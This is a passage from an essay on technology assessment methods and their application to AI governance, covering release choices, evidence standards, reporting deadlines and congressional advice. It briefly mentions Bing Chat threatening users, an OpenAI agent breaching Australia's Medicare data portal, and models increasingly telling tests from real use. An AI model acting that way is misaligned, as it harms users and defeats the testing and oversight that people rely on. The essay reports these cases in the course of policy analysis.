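In Rotterdam, the government was planning a new harbour and had recently been criticised for forcing through an unpopular freight railway. In 1996 it set aside a year for public debate on whether the harbour was needed. Nobody called this CTA, but Schot thought it did best on his criteria. Participants anticipated effects throughout the process, developed alternatives and came to question the case for expansion. They suggested water ferries, underground goods pipelines and bicycle buses to new nature areas. The government decided to build the harbour, but also to study whether some polluting activities could move elsewhere. Schot says this would never have happened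 without the open process, though he has no similar project to compare it with.

The participants were less impressed, and 71% of those surveyed said that citizens had little influence on the outcome. Many senior officials and industry representatives had stayed out of the open discussions and commented afterwards. Estimates of the extra land needed had ranged from zero to 2,000 hectares. The organisers announced general agreement on a shortage of about 1,000 hectares, but the participating non-governmental organisations disagreed. They said harbour companies were using their land inefficiently because expanding was cheaper than cleaning up polluted ground.

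### Who set the question

That dispute was partly about how to define the problem. If the problem is a shortage of land, people will argue about how much to add, but if it is wasteful use of existing land, a new harbour may be unnecessary. In reflexive assessment, the assessors examine their own framing by asking who defined the problem, which alternatives the definition excludes and who benefits from it. OTA's staff had little room to do this because congressional committees usually decided what the staff would study.

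People often frame an issue more narrowly during a conflict. Schot cites Jelsma and Wynne, who found that people trying to settle a controversy often separate technical facts from assumptions about society and limit discussion of solutions that don't use the technology. This makes agreement easier, but it may leave the most important objection unanswered.

Assessors can also examine their own methods. Voß (2016), in *Reflexively engaging with technologies of participation*, treats the citizen panel as an innovation that needs assessment like any other. He argues that academic criticism, protests and organised assessment exercises together help prevent a group of international experts from taking control of how the public participates. Reflexive assessment can expose a bias in CTA's own procedures, but it does not determine what a designer should build. Someone still has to decide when to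 stop questioning how the problem is framed and start work.

### Assessment inside the laboratory

In *Real-time technology assessment*, Guston and Sarewitz (2002) proposed making assessment part of scientific research from the start. Their example was nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the atomic scale, on which the US government was spending more than $400 million in 2001. Like Collingridge, they preferred small steps and close monitoring to prediction.

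Real-time TA has four parts, which run alongside the research and inform one another. Historians study how society responded to comparable technologies. Analysts map what research each laboratory is doing. Survey researchers and media analysts follow public attitudes. Assessors combine traditional forecasting with scenarios that scientists and lay people develop together. As an example, Guston and Sarewitz imagined tiny porous crystals that people could release into dirty air to capture pollutants. If early surveys showed that people feared breathing in the crystals, chemists could still change the design.

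They also suggested a way to test the approach. Assessors write a scenario, S, for the effects of a laboratory's work. Scientists and lay people discuss it and produce alternatives, S′ and S″. The scientists then make their research choices, and the assessors record whether the work develops towards S′ or S″ instead of S. The hypothesis is that these discussions lead scientists to choose research with better social effects. But scientists often change direction for other reasons, so a convincing test would need to include similar laboratories that held no discussions.

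Guston and Sarewitz also expected practical problems. Nanotechnology was already too varied for a single assessment, and the public might see little reason to discuss products that did not exist. They proposed starting with pilot projects that raised issues people were already arguing about.

Erik Fisher, a researcher at Arizona State University, tried a version without the lay public. After he had spent 33 months studying and working with engineers in one laboratory, his socio-technical integration research project coordinated 30 studies in laboratories in 13 countries. In each study, a social scientist or humanities scholar joined a laboratory, ideally for 12 weeks, and could use a set of questions to discuss current decisions with the researchers. They talked about the aims of the work, whom it might affect and what the researchers could do differently. The researchers decided for themselves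 whether to change anything.

Fisher reported to the US National Science Foundation that researchers came to see their work differently in 93% of the studies. Discussion of values increased in 83%, and researchers made practical changes in 66%. The visitors used the questions to structure discussions frequently in 11 studies, infrequently in 11 and never in eight. Research practices changed after the discussions in all 11 studies where the questions were used frequently, in about nine of the 11 where they were used infrequently and in none of the eight where they were not used.

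This pattern suggests that structured questions work better than a visitor's presence alone. However, the visitors chose whether to use the questions, and may have found them easier to use in laboratories already open to change. The visitors also documented the results themselves.

The changes were mostly modest. *STIR*, the project's annual report (Fisher and Guston, 2011), describes one laboratory where several people started wearing lab coats again after a visitor asked about safety. In another, a researcher was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stuck to plates. He found none after the wet cycle, then tested the dry cycle, a possibility that had come up in an earlier discussion with the visitor, and got far more revealing results. Elsewhere, a laboratory director began by saying, "We don't really make decisions around here." One participant in that study later exclaimed,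 "I guess this really is a decision!" Recognising a choice is a useful first step for CTA, but it does not show that a technology does less harm.

### Objections and replies

Firms usually control the money and the laboratory, and often decide whom to invite. The sustainable technology programme shows how this can lead to citizens being involved last, even when the organisers want to include them. A weaker group can walk out, but it loses its influence over the design. In a German assessment of herbicide-resistant crops, the environmental movement left and the project largely failed. Genus (2005) wants practitioners to base CTA on democratic principles and to study what limits the role of non-experts. *Democratising Agri-Biotechnology* (2009) describes a related concern of Lars Klüver, a long-time advocate of participation at the Danish Board of Technology. He said that participation had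 begun as a way for citizens to challenge policy assumptions but had become one more tool of government.

Schot replies that democracy was never a prominent goal of CTA. His criteria test whether the design process is changing, and he regards democratic criteria as a useful addition. He also expects wider participation to make design more democratic in practice. This answer is fair for a company improving a product, but less fair for a government that uses participation to win public trust, as the Dutch cabinet did in Rotterdam. A public body with its own budget can widen participation by inviting people whom firms would leave out. Outsiders occasionally become developers themselves, as when Greenpeace in Germany developed the Greenfreeze refrigerator, which used propane and butane instead of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Van den Ende and colleagues caution that citizens would find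 it much harder to develop a transport system or anything else that needs new infrastructure.

Participation also has no fixed goal. A group could follow every step of CTA and agree on a product that pollutes more, and engineers could develop wind power without any CTA. Schot replies that participants should define what is desirable as they go along, because nobody can settle it properly in advance. In 2001 he called broadening the design process an end in itself. He withdrew this in a later encyclopedia entry, writing that "broader" does not necessarily mean "better" and that broadening helps only if there is room for anticipation, reflexivity and learning. The revised position gives organisers conditions to aim for, but it still does not protect people absent from the discussion. Regulators would have to set minimum standards for pollution or safety separately.

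Schot himself calls the belief that CTA produces better technology an "assumption". His reasons for it are that designers who hear from more people should notice more problems, and that resistance can show them where a design needs work. The meat-substitute project supports the first reason, since it revealed the neglect of taste and texture. But neither Schot's cases nor Fisher's studies followed a product into use to see whether it did less harm than it otherwise would have. Defenders can reasonably say that too many things shape a technology for anyone to credit the result to a few meetings. If so, nobody could blame the meetings for a bad result either, and the case for CTA has to rest on smaller changes that observers can trace, such as a new line of research or a problem found before production.

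## Applying the three approaches to AI

Governments now get early warnings about AI from an international group of experts. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 asked for a recurring assessment, and its second edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, led the work, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. That category is more clearly defined than "AI", which Parson had listed among the technologies too loosely defined to regulate by name.

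Bengio's team makes no policy recommendations. OTA usually made none either, but it set out policy options, whereas Bengio's team describes what companies and governments already do and how well it seems to work. This restraint probably helps advisers from countries as different as China and the United Kingdom work on one document, but it leaves legislators without options to compare. The team also leaves its forecasts open. With the OECD, it set out four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a halt in progress to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive work, and judged all four plausible.

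The team calls the policymaker's problem the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early risk "entrenching ineffective interventions", and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge's dilemma of control is similar, but he worried about the technology becoming hard to change. Bengio and colleagues add that rules can become hard to change too. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had warned only that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary".

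Thresholds for computing power show how a rule can go out of date. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold does not count. A legislature that had written the threshold into law would have to amend the law, and major laws take years to pass while the best systems improve from month to month.

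Some proposed solutions resemble Collingridge's. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that institutions act on the best available evidence, state what they do not know, monitor the results and revise their controls. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind put off addressing some risks until they know more about the relevant capabilities, because remedies will then be easier to design. But they reject waiting for proof when the harm would be severe. Their plan relies on AI progressing without large jumps, but Bengio's team reports that researchers disagree about how predictable new capabilities are.

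### Task lengths and phone prices

Forecasters of AI do best with quantities they can measure repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of software task an AI agent could complete, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, was doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In March 2025, the best models completed half of the tasks that took a person about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

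If task length doubles every d months, it grows each year by a factor of 2^(12/d), which is about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and about 10 for 3.6 months. At the slower rate, a task length of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. Even a well-measured trend therefore gave a poor forecast, but anyone who followed the measurements could see the error and correct it.

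Second-order impacts are harder to follow. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that four chip designers took more than 90% of its supply, by value, in 2025. Manufacturers had expanded production partly by using capacity that once made ordinary memory. Phone makers then had to pay more for memory, and many passed the cost on. The latest estimates from the market research firm IDC, reported in Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive* (2026), are that supply agreements and AI orders account for about half of available memory capacity and that the average phone will cost 28.7% more in 2026 than in 2025. Cheap phones are disappearing fastest. IDC counted 533 million priced below $200 in 2025 and expects about 180 million in 2027.

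In 2024, the research group Epoch AI described the start of this chain in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, noting that fast memory was nearly sold out until 2026 and that much of its growth came from converting ordinary memory production. But Epoch AI wanted to know how far AI training could expand, so it treated memory as a limit on AI when analysing chip production and did not follow the effects to phone buyers. Bengio's team had narrowed the 2026 edition to risks from the most advanced capabilities, and a price rise caused by building data centres doesn't depend on what any model can do. The edition leaves out environmental impacts, and its chapter on systemic risks covers jobs and human autonomy.

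Specialists in the phone market saw the memory shortage but badly underestimated it. In December 2025, Popal, Reith and Scarsella's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Grow 1.5% in 2025* forecast that shipments would fall by 0.9% in 2026 and that the average price would be $465, only about 2% above the 2025 level. IDC (2026) raised the expected fall to 12.9% by February and 13.9% by May. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast a 16.7% fall and an average price of $581. By December, the expected fall in shipments was down to 14%. An assessor in 2024 could have found this effect without predicting AI's abilities, by asking who else bought memory, though one missed effect does not show that assessors miss them all.

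### How much evidence a rule needs

If forecasts are unreliable, legislators might reasonably wait for harm to appear before they regulate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who favour a high bar for regulation. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would depart from existing regulation only once people understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. He has a good point about bans, because if a criminal can get the same help from a search engine, banning a model imposes a burden without making anyone safer.

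Casper and colleagues reply that the right standard of evidence depends on the kind of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a system, as a ban on an ingredient does for food, while process rules govern how they go about it, as a requirement for nutrition labels does. A lack of evidence may justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule now, because the rule will produce that evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one of them as of February 2025, a government institute for AI.

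They also argue that the evidence will stay biased if developers decide what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on their causes. Companies even have a legal reason not to record dangers, since an opponent in court can use those records against them. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article with care, but they do not answer the argument about costly rules.

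They respond to the complaint that 15 measures would burden developers by saying that the largest companies have already promised to take many of these steps. They respond to the fear that reports will lead to stricter regulation by saying that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators. They are less convincing on computing thresholds. They treat unnecessary paperwork as the main drawback of a badly drawn registration threshold, and call it practically negligible. But such a threshold may also exempt a dangerous model, and officials would then receive no evidence about it.

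The two sides have moved closer. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count prediction, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, along with observed harm. Governor Gavin Newsom had requested their work in September 2024, after vetoing an AI safety bill on the ground that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. They support outside testing, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm after release. They also warn that early choices can shape technology and policy for a long time, and want officials to be able to revise or replace thresholds. Casper and his co-authors could accept nearly all of this. The two sides still disagree about whether to limit AI systems because of severe harms that have never happened. Incident reports may not provide proof of such harms in time.

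### Two ways to release a model

A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run the model, or it can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send requests. Collingridge's criteria compare these choices by what would happen if the release proved to be a mistake.

| | Published weights | Model served by the developer |
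|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Nobody can watch every copy, but any researcher can study the model | The developer can watch its use, but outsiders depend on what it discloses |
| Response time | A corrected version does not replace the copies people already have | The developer can change or withdraw the model for everyone at once |
| Control cost | No remedy reaches every copy | Customers must rebuild whatever relied on the model |

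Serving a model is more corrigible than publishing its weights, which is close to irreversible. Bengio and colleagues note that people can copy and modify published models outside any controlled environment, which makes misuse harder to prevent and trace. But the advantage of serving shrinks as customers come to depend on the served model. A few models already support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread to all these applications, and repairs after release disrupt users. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it after the developer withdraws it. Collingridge, who wanted several technologies to stay available, would have counted that in favour of publishing.

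Croy's objection applies here too, because a ranking by flexibility doesn't show that flexibility is worth the benefits given up for it. Keeping a weak model's weights private gives up independent research for little gain in safety. The case for keeping weights private is stronger if a model might help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025 several companies could not rule this out in tests before release, and added safeguards to their new models.

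### Fifteen days, 72 hours and 90 days

Being able to correct a served model quickly is of limited use if nobody reports the mistake. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Even though the error was small, the officials who needed to check for damage could not respond for about three months.

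Two American states have set much shorter deadlines. According to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), since January 2026 California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and starting in January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue. The reporting period also starts only when the developer learns of an incident, and a breach with minor effects may not count as critical. Even a prompt report would go to state officials, not to a foreign government.

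Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants a delay at an earlier stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give people some time to find the model's faults before it influenced a successor.

These periods can be roughly compared using the trend that Kinniment and colleagues measured. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete grows by about 2% in 72 hours, 10% in 15 days, 46% in 60 days and 77% in 90 days. The reporting deadlines are short even by the standards of AI, while Amodei's wait could erase much of a company's lead. Yet 90 days may be too short to reveal a serious fault. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so some faults may appear only after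 the wait is over.

Competition makes waiting particularly hard to sustain. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and governments face similar pressure from other countries. The legislation Amodei proposes could hold American rivals to the same wait but would not bind developers abroad. Reporting is much less of a burden. A company may still keep quiet if its competitors do, but a common deadline removes the advantage of silence. Competition also weakens the case for withholding weights, because once one company has published a capable model, others protect the public less by keeping similar models private. However, competition can make control easier for customers of served models, since they can switch suppliers if one model proves faulty.

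### What a thousand Americans changed

Outsiders usually meet an AI system after its developer has trained it, for example when a company pays them to find faults. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, involved outsiders earlier by asking about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant suggestions, turned the most widely supported ones into a list of principles, and trained a model to follow it. For comparison, they trained another model on principles written by Anthropic's staff.

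About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on the needs of disabled people. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on all nine social dimensions the researchers tested, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the list it then used in training.

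In Schot's terms this was mostly first-order learning, because the company found out what people wanted from a chatbot. The participants did not decide whether to build one or what data to train it on, and Anthropic chose which of their ideas to keep. But the researchers also built a second version without the public's help and measured the difference, a comparison missing from Schot's cases and Fisher's laboratory studies. They tested only the models' answers, though, and did not follow users to see whether the change reduced harm.

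### Who assesses AI for Congress

*Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) reports that 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million in May 2025 to restart OTA. They did not get it, and in 2026 Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* still described OTA as the most obvious missing piece in Congress's system of advice. Formal support for a revival had been shrinking, with co-sponsors of a House bill to update the office falling from 51 in the 2019–20 Congress to 31 in the next and 11 in the one after. The $6 million would have funded a much smaller office than the old one, which cost $22 million a year when it closed. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now need about $100 million.

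The Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office, now does much of the work OTA once did. In 2019 it set up a science and technology assessment team, which has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. By September 2025 the team had published close to 40 technology assessments. It also writes short guides, such as a two-page explanation of AI agents, and scans for technologies that could affect Americans within ten years.

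The team's position was uncertain for much of 2025. That June the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49% cut to GAO's funding, according to *OTA*, a page by CSRL, a group that campaigns to revive the office. The head of GAO, Gene Dodaro, warned that the cut would force him to stop work that committees had requested and to cut back investment in science and technology. In November Congress passed a spending law that kept GAO's budget about level. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

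Congressional staff fill the gap with briefings from AI companies and with outside fellows, some from programmes linked to the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, as much as the House Democrats had requested for OTA. Germany, by contrast, kept its parliamentary assessment office and had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched.
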